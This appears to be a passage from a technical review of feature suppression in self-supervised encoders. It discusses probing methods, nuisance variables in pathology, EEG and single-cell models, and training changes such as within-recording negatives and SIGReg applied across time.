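*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) provides better evidence of forgetting. Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on simulated images of particle showers. Three factors generated each image: the particle's energy and two numbers describing the shower's shape. The two training views shared all three factors and differed only in random grain, so the objective did not reward the encoder for discarding any of them. At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted new linear probes.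 In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the average share of variance the probes explained rose and then fell abruptly, by 0.14 to 0.28, while the loss kept falling. With grainier images, three runs reached 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.407 for the untrained encoder, then fell by 0.22 to 0.26. Those encoders had clearly learned information that the linear probes could no longer recover.

The information loss was more specific than the average suggests. In the 13 declining runs that Kakati examined most closely, two combinations of the three factors could still be decoded almost perfectly, but a third could not. Nonlinear probes did no better at recovering it. Kakati suggests feature suppression as one possible cause but does not rule out optimiser instability.

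Effective rank rose during the decline in all 13 runs. Kakati tracked eleven statistics that need no labels, including the loss and effective rank, and eight of them had better values in the declining runs than in the others at every checkpoint after the decline began. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. Even the best combination of method and statistic, chosen afterwards, detected only 9 of 26 declines in time. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest effective rank always selected one at or after the start of the decline, which reduced explained variance by a median of 0.21.

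In Pendharkar's experiments, encoders that omitted the random bit also had a high effective rank, about 40. A low rank doesn't prove that the signal was lost either. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) points out that a model can merge situations that lead to the same future, which lowers the rank, and still predict perfectly.

A simpler check measures the spread of the representations, but it can trigger when they have only shrunk. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which trains on patients' health records, stopped one run when the standard deviation fell below 0.05. The vectors from that run were on average 16 times smaller than those of a healthy comparison encoder, but their effective rank was similar, so most of the directions were still in use.

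The total loss does not reliably reveal even complete collapse. Radha and Goktas (2026) explain in *UWM-JEPA* that regularisers such as VICReg's settle near a fixed value, which can make the loss curves of collapsed and healthy encoders almost identical. They recommend using a probe instead and treat a score near zero as direct evidence of collapse. But such a score is not enough to establish collapse, because a probe for one variable also scores near zero when the encoder omits only that variable. One of their models failed the probe even though its representation did not have an especially low rank, which fits feature suppression better than collapse.

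### Linear and nonlinear probes

Karmann and colleagues repeated their measurements with linear probes. The last row of the table is for a tuned variant of LeWorldModel that applies SIGReg across time steps.

| Encoder | Feature | Linear probe error | Six-layer probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Ball in Pong | 0.607 | 0.143 |
| LeWorldModel, default | Ball in Pong | 1.087 | 0.999 |
| LeWorldModel, default | Wood background in Golf | 0.727 | 0.084 |
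| LeWorldModel variant, tuned | Dinosaur | 0.900 | 0.003 |

The six-layer probe recovered the dinosaur almost perfectly from the variant's representation, although the linear probe's result alone would have suggested that the variant had lost it. A powerful probe's failure is stronger evidence that a feature is gone than a linear probe's failure, but it isn't proof, because another probe might succeed. Even when a powerful probe succeeds, the feature may still be hard for a simple controller or classifier to use.

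Probe results also depend on whether the probe reads the encoder's output or the predictor's. Tuned LeWorldModel's error for the ball in Pong was 0.163 when the probe read encodings of real frames and 0.471 when it read representations predicted over five steps. The encoder therefore mostly kept the ball's position, but the predictor lost much of that information. A planner that relies on the predicted representations would have trouble with the ball.

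### Varying one feature at a time

Researchers with a simulator can also look for a feature without fitting a probe. Karmann and colleagues moved one object in Golf through its full range, kept everything else fixed and plotted the path of the representation in two dimensions. In LeWorldModel's plots, moving an obstacle left the representation at almost a single point, while shifting the wood background produced a long, tangled curve.

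Such a plot shows how much the representation responds to each feature, which a probe score doesn't. But a probe could still read a feature whose path looks like a point by magnifying the small changes, and a clear path might change shape when the other objects move.

The ratio of a path's length to the straight-line distance between its ends measures how tangled the path is, with 1 meaning a straight line. In Pong, the average ratio was 25.3 for the untrained encoder, which helps explain why the linear probe read the ball so much worse than the six-layer probe did. The average was only 1.2 for the inverse-dynamics model, even though its encoder had lost all information about the ball, so a low ratio does not show that a representation is complete.

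### When a correlated feature stands in for the signal

If the bats in Pong always follow the ball, a probe can find them in a representation that records only the ball. The same mistake is possible when they follow it imperfectly. If the correlation between the positions of ball and bat is $r$, a linear probe can predict the bat from the ball with an error of

$$1 - r^2$$

For $r = 0.95$, the error is 0.0975. This is below Karmann and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, so the encoder would count as having kept the bats, although it contains no information about them beyond what the ball provides.

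A more powerful probe makes this problem worse because it can also use nonlinear relationships. Karmann and colleagues could limit the problem by randomising their games. With existing recordings, researchers can instead test the probe on cases where the usual relationship does not hold, such as when a player misses the ball. If the probe still places the bat next to the ball, it is inferring the bat's position from the ball's.

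### When the signal is too weak for the probe

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a signal is missing when it is only faint. Suppose that one coordinate of a representation is an exact copy of a signal with variance 1, scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.01. A linear probe must multiply that coordinate by 100. Most probes penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and with $n$ labelled examples, a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weight and a coordinate of standard deviation $\epsilon$, the expected error is about

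$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n\epsilon^2}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the error is 0.83 for 1,000 labels and 0.008 for 100,000, even though the encoder and the information it contains are the same in both cases.

One remedy is to whiten the representation before training the probe, which gives every direction the same variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that a common type of linear classifier favours features in high-variance directions and that whitening removes this bias. However, whitening also magnifies low-variance directions that contain only noise, and a probe trained on few labels can easily overfit to them.

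Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, show how severe this overfitting can be by fitting linear probes to 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after making 40% of the labels wrong. For one pretrained network, a probe with default settings reached 49.0% accuracy using all 1,280 directions of the representation and 85.0% using only the 60 with the largest variance. Tuning the probe's regularization penalty worked slightly better than selecting directions.

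Both fixes suited these networks, which had been trained on labels and held nearly all the information about the classes in their largest directions. But a suppressed signal may lie in a small direction, so cutting the small directions would delete it and a strong penalty would hide it. A poor score from a probe with few labels therefore doesn't show whether the signal is weak or missing. Adding labels can help, because an error that keeps falling suggests the signal is present.

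Karmann and colleagues had a million labeled samples, far more than most studies, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain why they couldn't find the ball. Low numerical precision might still have hidden a very faint trace of it, since they trained and probed partly in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

### An early phase that can pass

Probing too early in training can also mislead. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a phase near the start of training in which a JEPA's prediction loss drops quickly while its representations remain useless for later tasks. This phase affects models whose targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. At first the copy is so close to the encoder that the model can lower its loss without learning anything about the data. The phase lasted thousands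 of steps on both images and sensor recordings before the models recovered. According to the paper, a model leaves this phase once its encoder changes faster than the copy can follow, and the risk also depends on how much of the input is masked during training. De Melo Costa and colleagues likewise treat the slow copy and the masking as controls on which features can start to grow.

During this phase, a rising loss can be a good sign. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) trains two JEPAs on heart recordings. Both losses fell sharply at first, one of them to 0.0007, and rose again within a few epochs. The paper treats a loss that stays that low as a typical sign of collapse. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a study of brain recordings, flags any run whose loss drops below 0.001 in the first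 500 steps. This rule might also flag a run that would have recovered, although losses from different models are not directly comparable.

Some early collapses persist. In *Clin-JEPA*, a run that trained the encoder without a warm-up period collapsed within the first few thousand steps, and the spread of its representations levelled off at 0.039, below the alarm threshold.

The dinosaur is lost for a different reason. LeWorldModel has no slowly updated copy of the encoder, so prediction can't become trivial in this way. In the early phase, the whole representation is useless but later improves, whereas in Dino, the sky and hearts became easy to read within about 10,000 steps and stayed that way, while the dinosaur disappeared for good. A single probe at step 5,000 could therefore lead researchers to reject an encoder that was about to recover and approve one that was about to lose the dinosaur.

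## Observations of models trained on natural data

Researchers chose the nuisance variables in the simulated and planted examples, but medical and biological data already contain them. The colours of a tissue image depend on which hospital stained the tissue, a brain recording depends on the person, and a cell's gene activity depends far more on the type of cell than on a change to one gene. Several groups have measured what information self-supervised models keep when trained on such data.

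Studies of models trained on natural data support three claims that are easy to confuse. A nuisance is encoded if a probe can read it from the representation. It is dominant if it affects the distances between representations more than the signal does. The signal is absent if the raw data contain it but no adequate probe can read it from the representation. Only the signal's absence is feature suppression, and most studies of pretrained models show only that a nuisance is encoded or dominant.

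A representation can retain a small signal even when a nuisance variable dominates it. Suppose that one coordinate is −10 or 10 depending on the hospital, and another is −1 or 1 depending on whether the tissue is healthy or cancerous. Two cancer images from different hospitals are then 20 apart, while a cancer image and a healthy image from the same hospital are only 2 apart. The hospital dominates the distances, but a linear probe can still identify the tissue type without error.

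Showing that a representation lacks a signal is harder than showing that it contains one. A probe may fail because it had too few labels or the wrong form, or because the recordings never contained the signal. A network trained directly on the labels can test the last explanation, because its success would show that the recordings contain the signal.

Van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive speech model encoded both the speaker and the speech sounds, since linear probes could predict each from its representations. The probes' success does not show whether the speaker was dominant, because a probe can give a large weight to a direction that contributes little to the distances between representations.

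### Hospitals in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and scans. The scans are so large that models process them as small square tiles. Every laboratory's images have distinctive characteristics, not all of which come from colour. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocols as further sources of differences between medical centres.

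Developers train most encoders for these tiles with DINOv2 or a similar joint-embedding method, which matches the representations of different crops of the same image. Two crops of a tile share its stain and scanner, so both contain the hospital's signature, just as successive frames contain the same fixed noise. Developers often also alter the colours during training, but this may not remove the whole signature.

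de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. The tiles covered five cancer types and five centres. For each tile, they found the 50 nearest tiles in the representation and computed a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

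Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, so its neighbourhoods depended more on the centre than on the type of cancer. Yet logistic regression, a linear classifier, identified the cancer type from Phikon-v2's representations with 83% accuracy, the highest of any encoder (Virchow2 reached 79%). It also identified the centre with 99% accuracy. Phikon-v2's representations therefore retained the cancer type even though the centre dominated them.

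De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy for cancer type comes from recognising the centre, because the two accuracies rise together across encoders. Recognising the centre alone would not help much, because the best guess given the mix of tiles is right 25% of the time with or without knowing the centre, even though five of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer type were missing. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Each slide supplied ten tiles, so a classifier could have recognised individual slides unless the cross-validation kept each slide's tiles together. Phikon-v2 had also trained on images from TCGA. However, some tiles may show too little tissue to identify the cancer, which would lower every encoder's score.

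The dominance of the centre signal did cause errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, 20% of them would have come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, gives similar results. It contains around 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes that developed it, reports that all 20 encoders had robustness deficits and that a tile's hospital could be predicted from their representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

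PathoROB's own robustness index counts only neighbours that share either the tissue type or the hospital, but not both. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many tiles have no such neighbours nearby. On Camelyon, a dataset of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, only 10–46% of the tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder. They therefore propose a margin that exists for every tile:

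$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest tiles from the same hospital with the other type of tissue, and $d_{\text{tissue}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue type from the other hospital. Both averages exclude tiles from the same slide. A negative margin means that the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue type does. In the example with two coordinates, ordinary distances would give a margin of (2 − 20)/(2 + 20), or about −0.82.

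The table shows Camelyon results for four of the 20 pathology encoders and a DINOv2 encoder trained on natural images. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 13% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65% |
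| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B, natural images | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 35% |

Hibou-L most clearly shows a dominant nuisance variable alongside a signal that is still present. Based on its median margin, a typical tile is about 2.6 times as far from matching tissue from the other hospital as from the opposite type of tissue from the same hospital. A nearest-neighbour classifier still detects tumours with 97% accuracy because a tile's closest neighbours usually share both its tissue type and its hospital. Across encoders, the nearest tile that shared only one of the two was typically about the 149th closest.

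Tumour accuracy is a poor predictor of which encoders the hospital dominates. Four encoders with nearly the same tumour accuracy, about 0.97, covered almost the whole range of margins. Hospital accuracy predicted the ranking by margin much better, with a rank correlation of −0.94.

On Camelyon, the encoder trained on natural images reached 0.919 for telling tumour from normal tissue, just below the worst pathology encoder's 0.926. The task is apparently easy and needs no pathology training, so Camelyon is a poor test of whether encoders drop small signals.

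*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also helps distinguish a biological signal that is missing from one that is present but dominated by nuisance variables. Further training against hospital differences raised every encoder's PathoROB index, by 0.048 to 0.366, but changed the average accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers for biological classes by no more than 0.005. If the original encoders had lacked much of the biological signal, recovering it would probably have raised accuracy more, although the new encoders could have gained some information and lost other information.

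Dominance still matters for later tasks, particularly when the labels are confounded. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis. Encoders with lower margins lost more accuracy, and the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. These probes learned a spurious feature from their labels, which can happen even when the encoder has kept the signal perfectly.

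Some encoders are more robust to natural variation. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* examines soft-tissue tumours, using the same kinds of tissue stained and scanned in different ways. It describes the robustness of UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN as encouraging, especially when the downstream classifier was trained on a few slides with varied stains.

The training method may also matter, but there is little evidence on JEPAs. GenBio-PathFM adds a JEPA-based stage to DINO-style training. It was the only encoder that no other beat on both the median margin and the worst tenth of tiles in any of three datasets. Grisi and colleagues caution that it also differs from the others in size and training data, so the JEPA stage may not explain this result.

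### A subtler signal in prostate tissue

Grading prostate cancer is a better test because the signal is less obvious. Pathologists classify the arrangement of glands into Gleason patterns, and they often disagree about these patterns. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven encoders on 2,770 tiles from nine slides, each from a different patient. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each tile as benign or as one of the Gleason patterns. In one test, they trained and scored the classifier on tiles from the same slide. In the other, they trained it on eight slides and scored it on the ninth. The table adds a baseline, calculated here from the published tile counts, that always guesses the most common label in the training tiles.

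| Representation | Same slide | New slide |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 55% | 46% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72% | 47% |
| Virchow2 | 72% | 47% |
| UNI | 77% | 52% |
| HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue | 80% | 60% |

On a new slide, four of the seven encoders did at most about one percentage point better than this baseline. They still separated benign tissue from cancer better than they separated patterns 3 and 4. All seven strongly encoded which of the nine slides a tile came from, and a classifier could identify the slide with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance.

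This result is closer to an absent signal than any result on Camelyon, but the same-slide scores point to another explanation. The encoder may record the pattern in a format that differs between slides, as in Gulati and Nemenman's pendulum experiment, where the arcs from different films did not line up. A classifier could then learn one slide's format and fail on another slide.

However, the same-slide scores may overstate how much the encoders record. Neighbouring tiles look alike and often have the same pattern, so a classifier could do well by recognising a region of the slide. The mix of patterns also differs between slides, which explains why even the guessing baseline is nine points higher on the same slide.

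In the new-slide test, eight patients may be too few for any method to learn the difference between patterns 3 and 4, and a nearest-neighbour classifier is especially sensitive to a dominant nuisance variable. Training a network on the raw tiles and labels from the same eight slides would help separate these explanations. If that network succeeded where powerful probes on the encoders failed, the case for suppression would be much stronger.

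HistoEncoder encoded the slide most strongly and also graded new slides best, so the encoders do not show a simple trade-off between encoding the slide and encoding the grade. A model with more information about prostate tissue may be better at recognising both.

Grisi and colleagues also found stronger dominance with finer labels when they tested four encoders that represent whole slides instead of tiles. On a set of 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, the median margins ranged from −0.41 to 0.26. On a larger set with six grades of cancer, all four medians were negative, ranging from −0.47 to −0.09. The change may not be due to the labels alone, because the larger set also contained different patients.

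### People in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal differs between people for reasons that have little to do with what they are doing, so a person's identity is a nuisance variable when the task is to detect a temporary state.

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, studied three models that learned to predict hidden parts of EEG recordings. CBraMod reconstructs the raw signal with a squared-error loss and was trained on about 9,000 hours of recordings. REVE also reconstructs the raw signal, but with an absolute-error loss, and was trained on about 60,000 hours. LaBraM predicts codes that summarise the frequencies in each segment and was trained on about 2,500 hours.

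Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the representations came from differences between people. If person $c$ has $n_c$ segments with an average representation $\bar f_c$, and $\bar f$ is the overall average, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c \lVert \bar f_c - \bar f \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f \rVert^2}$$

where $i$ runs over all the segments. The share was 13 to 89 times what random Gaussian vectors would give. Linear probes could also identify the person from a segment with 59–99% accuracy. Identity was thus encoded, and it accounted for much more of the variance than the task labels did.

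Whether the models also lost the signal depends on the task. The next table compares linear probes on the three pretrained models with a linear classifier on about 100 hand-designed features and with four neural networks trained from scratch on the labels. All methods were tested on people outside the training set. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.50.

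| Task | People | Hand-designed features | Networks trained from scratch | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | 0.85 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | 0.59 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | 0.54 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.54–0.56 |
| High or low stress | 17 | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.44–0.50 |

On the mental arithmetic task, hand-designed features show that the recordings contain the signal, and the pretrained models did clearly worse. However, the models do not seem to have suppressed the signal entirely. Lin and colleagues removed the directions that separated people's average representations, which for 36 people meant deleting 35 directions from representations of 200 or 512 numbers. A linear probe could then no longer identify the person, but accuracy on the arithmetic task rose by 12 percentage points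 for LaBraM, 6 for CBraMod and 7 for REVE.

Deleting directions cannot add information, so the signal was already present, but differences between people had made it hard for a probe to find a rule that worked for everyone. After the deletion, LaBraM's accuracy was 0.875, slightly higher than with the hand-designed features. The other two models reached about 0.77 and 0.83, so they may still have lacked part of the signal or encoded it in a form that a linear probe could not use. Removing identity improved accuracy for all three models on four datasets, including this one, where earlier research had established a brain signature of the task.

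The stress results do not support any conclusion about pretraining. No method did much better than chance, so the recordings may not contain a usable signal, or 17 people may be too few to find it. Lin and colleagues report that the stress label became harder to predict from deeper layers of the models, and they interpret this as the loss of a modest signal. But accuracy started at 0.47 to 0.49, already below chance, so these results do not show a clear signal that could have been lost.

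An earlier evaluation on the same stress data reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but it included the same people in training and testing. For 14 of the 17 people, the stress label never changed between recordings, so a classifier could get most answers right by recognising the person. The high score was evidence that the model encoded identity, not that it had detected stress.

An Alzheimer's diagnosis does not change between segments of a person's recording, so it is part of what distinguishes that person from others. Removing the differences between people would also remove information about the diagnosis. High accuracy on new patients could come from a marker of the disease or from stable traits that happen to be more common among the Alzheimer's patients in the dataset.

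Lin and colleagues also looked for the part of the EEG signal that reveals identity. EEG contains a smooth background whose power falls as frequency rises, along with narrower peaks at particular frequencies. When they removed the background, accuracy at predicting identity fell by 9 to 19 points in LaBraM and CBraMod but by no more than 1.2 points in REVE. Removing the peaks had almost no effect in any model.

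The background accounts for most of the variance at low frequencies. Its role in CBraMod fits the linear result that reconstruction with a squared error favours large variables. REVE might behave differently because it uses the absolute error, which puts less weight on large errors. But the models also differ in their data, architecture and other training goals, and REVE still identified people more accurately than the other two, so the comparison does not show which objective is better at keeping a temporary state.

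Researchers have described how the choice of training pairs could make a model of heart or wearable-device recordings lose a signal completely. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Dynamical System Representations for Physiological Time-Series*, warn that common alterations, such as rescaling a recording, may change the diagnosis it supports. A contrastive encoder that learns to ignore the alteration would then treat recordings with different diagnoses as the same. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LingSante-Pulse*, make a similar point about matching segments from different times, which can suppress information about when an event happened. These arguments do not show that any particular medical model has lost diagnostic information.

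### Gene changes in single cells

Researchers can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell by counting the RNA molecules each gene produced. In a perturbation experiment, they increase or reduce the activity of one or two genes and record how the others respond. The response is usually small compared with the differences in activity between genes in an unperturbed cell.

A high correlation between predicted and measured gene activity can therefore be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that activity varies between genes with a standard deviation of 1, and that a perturbation adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that predicts the unperturbed cell's gene activity would still have a correlation of 0.995 with the true result.

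Several large models are trained on data from millions of cells. scGPT, for example, learns by reconstructing hidden gene-activity values, much as a masked autoencoder reconstructs hidden image patches. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five such pretrained models and two other deep-learning models with very simple baselines.

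Their main dataset contained 100 single-gene perturbations and 124 pairs. They fine-tuned the models on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half. For a pair of genes A and B, the additive baseline is

$$\hat y = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average results of perturbing each gene alone and $y_0$ is the unperturbed average. Every model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which used none of the training pairs. The models also failed to identify cases where two genes had an unexpected joint effect. None did better at this than a baseline that always predicts the unperturbed cell.

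For most genes, scGPT and two other pretrained models, UCE and scBERT, predicted the same activity whichever genes the experimenters had changed. Most of the models also predicted almost no change when two haemoglobin genes were perturbed together, even though perturbing either one alone had a strong effect. We would expect this from models that reproduce a cell's baseline state and ignore the small modulation.

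No deep-learning model consistently beat the average of the training results at predicting the effects of single-gene perturbations that were missing from the training data. *Systema* also found that three prediction methods performed similarly to simple averages on ten datasets. A simple baseline also beat the leading deep-learning methods in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025).

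A poor prediction does not show that the representation lacks the signal, however, because the part of the model that produces the prediction may be at fault. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this by placing the learned representations in a linear model:

$$Y \approx G W P^\top + b$$

Here $Y$ contains the perturbation results, $G$ has a vector for each measured gene, $P$ has a vector for each perturbation, $b$ is the average result and $W$ is fitted to the data. The linear model was more accurate than predicting the average result when it used gene vectors from scGPT or scFoundation, another pretrained model, and it did at least as well as scGPT itself. The pretrained vectors therefore contained some useful information that scGPT's decoder had not used. But they did not consistently outperform vectors computed directly from the training data with PCA.

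The choice of pretraining data seems to matter more. The only method that consistently beat the others was a linear model whose perturbation vectors came from a separate set of perturbation experiments. Ordinary collections of cells may contain too little information about the effects of changing a gene, in which case even an encoder that kept everything would struggle with the task. The test data also came from cancer cells, which some of the pretrained models had not seen.

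*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes a model that predicted poorly but still distinguished between perturbations. The researchers trained scGPT on simulated unperturbed cells, attached a second network and fine-tuned both on perturbation data. The combined model had a larger error than simply using the average perturbed cell as the prediction, but its predictions scored 0.962 on a measure of whether each could be matched to the correct perturbation. This ability may have come from the fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence of what scGPT had kept from pretraining.

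By contrast, models designed to predict the effects of perturbations, including scGPT, scored close to chance on a benchmark described in *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026). The task was to identify which gene caused an observed change in a type of cell the models had not seen. This again tests complete models on an unfamiliar cell type, and a different readout might have produced better answers from the same representations.

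Researchers still disagree about how well these models perform. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that considers the question open, notes that linear baselines do better on many benchmarks but that the pretrained models do better on the measures used in some newer ones.

A more direct test of suppression would use cells that have already been perturbed. A researcher could train a powerful probe to identify the altered gene from a frozen pretrained encoder's output, and train the same kind of probe on the raw gene activity. If only the probe on the raw data succeeded, even with many labelled cells, the encoder would have lost the information about the perturbation.

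## Interventions that change the objective or the data

Studying a finished encoder can show that a signal is weak or missing, but not which part of training caused this. To find the cause, researchers can change one part of training, keep the rest the same and check whether the signal returns. The remedies below train without actions, rewards or labels, although several research groups used labels to choose the settings. Each remedy replaces the bias towards constant features with a different assumption about what matters, and that assumption can be wrong for some tasks.

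### Negatives from the same recording

Gulati and Nemenman changed only the line-up in the InfoNCE loss. For frame $t$ of recording $n$, the usual negatives come from the same moment in other recordings. The new ones come from other moments in the same recording:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{across}} = \{z_t^{(m)} : m \neq n\}, \qquad \mathcal{N}_{\text{within}} = \{z_{t'}^{(n)} : t' \neq t\}$$

A constant nuisance then cancels. Suppose that a candidate's similarity score is the sum of a part $c$ that depends on the dust and a part $r_j$ that depends on the pendulum. Every candidate has the same dust, so

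$$\frac{\exp(c + r_+)}{\sum_j \exp(c + r_j)} = \frac{\exp(r_+)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j)}$$

Encoding the dust no longer lowers the loss. A trained network's scores may not separate so cleanly, but no network can tell candidates apart by something they all share. The usual loss bounds the mutual information between the prediction and target at a given time step, while the new loss bounds their mutual information conditional on the recording.

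With this change, the probe error under fixed noise followed the supervised baseline at every noise strength, for both the moving dot and the pendulum. The two-number pendulum code again formed a ring ordered by angle. Since the encoder, predictor and data stayed the same, this is strong evidence that comparing across recordings caused the failure in these two contrastive methods. It does not explain why the JEPA with VICReg failed on the same dot, because that model has no negatives to change. Gulati and Nemenman leave open whether a similar change would help such models.

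Noise that drifts slowly is still a problem. In 17-frame videos, the error was low when the noise changed at every frame or never changed, but it peaked when the noise's correlation time was about 17 frames. Like the dot's position, such noise changes enough to distinguish the frames of one recording but slowly enough to be predictable. The peak was barely visible at moderate noise strengths and grew with stronger noise. Longer recordings lowered the peak, whereas they had not helped at all with the usual negatives. The excess error over the supervised baseline fell roughly as a power of the recording's length, and Gulati and Nemenman have no theory for why.

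This remedy assumes that the signal changes within a recording and that each recording covers enough of the system's states. If the pendulum hangs still, all the candidates look alike and the encoder has nothing to learn from. If it completes several identical swings, the same state recurs and the loss pushes its copies apart. Gulati and Nemenman therefore recommend limiting such recordings to one period.

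The objective also doesn't reward the encoder for retaining constant features that a later task needs, such as the pendulum's length or, in a brain recording, an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing the two kinds of negatives but did not test this.

### Regularising across time

For models without negatives, the regulariser can be changed instead. SIGReg usually compares representations from many recordings, so differences between recordings can satisfy it even if the representations don't change within each one. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models trained on robot demonstrations. The representations gradually lost information about movement, even though standard safeguards against collapse kept them diverse across scenes.

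Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026), in *LeNEPA*, apply SIGReg to the representations within each recording. For $B$ recordings of $T$ steps, the basic form is

$$L_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \text{SIGReg}\big(\{z_{b,1}, \dots, z_{b,T}\}\big)$$

In experiments on heart recordings and synthetic time series, only this placement of SIGReg, among those tested individually, gave lasting improvements on both. The experiments did not add a constant nuisance, however, so they do not directly test whether the method prevents feature suppression.

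Karmann and colleagues provide that test with variants of LeWorldModel trained on their video games. The table gives six-layer probe errors. The pooled version combines the frames of all episodes into one set. Each column uses SIGReg weights chosen separately for each game with the help of probes.

| Game | Feature | SIGReg across episodes | SIGReg across time | SIGReg on pooled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
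| Pong | Ball | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| | Bats | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.004 |
| | Score | 0.012 | 1.002 | 0.008 |
| Dino | Dinosaur | 0.751 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| | Cactus | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.650 |
| | Clouds | 0.059 | 1.004 | 0.498 |
| | Hearts | 0.011 | 0.971 | 0.007 |
| Golf | Average of all features | 0.760 | 0.985 | 0.299 |

Regularising across time recovered the ball, the dinosaur and the cactus but lost the score, the clouds and the hearts. This reversal is good evidence that the kind of variation a regulariser requires helps determine which features the model encodes.

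A short argument explains the loss of constant features. Suppose the regulariser succeeds perfectly, so that the frames of every recording follow the same standard Gaussian. If $b$ is the background, then

$$p(z \mid b) = \mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{for every } b$$

To get a perfect score, the encoder must suppress everything that stays constant, so the representation of a randomly chosen frame is independent of the background. The encoder also suppresses a feature when all the negatives share it.

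That argument does not explain why the encoder lost the bats, which move, or almost everything in Golf. One possible reason is that each episode had only four frames, so SIGReg had to estimate the distribution of a 192-number representation from four vectors. Chemeris and colleagues, by contrast, divided each recording into 200 segments and applied SIGReg to vectors of 64 numbers.

Pooling the frames constrains their total variation without specifying how much must come from within an episode, so it doesn't force out features that stay constant within an episode. It worked very well in Pong, but in Dino the probe recovered only about a third of the variance in the cactus's position and half of the variance in the clouds' positions. Pooling also failed to prevent slow-feature collapse on the robot videos in the H-JEPA study.

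Regularising across time favours keeping whatever moves, so it could preserve leaves blowing in the wind as well as a pendulum. Predicting further ahead can remove some moving nuisances. In H-JEPA, Zhang and colleagues stack several predictors, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. They tested it in a four-room maze with an agent and a distractor that moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. A jump is more likely over a longer horizon, so the distractor is harder to predict. Its position became harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's remained easy to recover.

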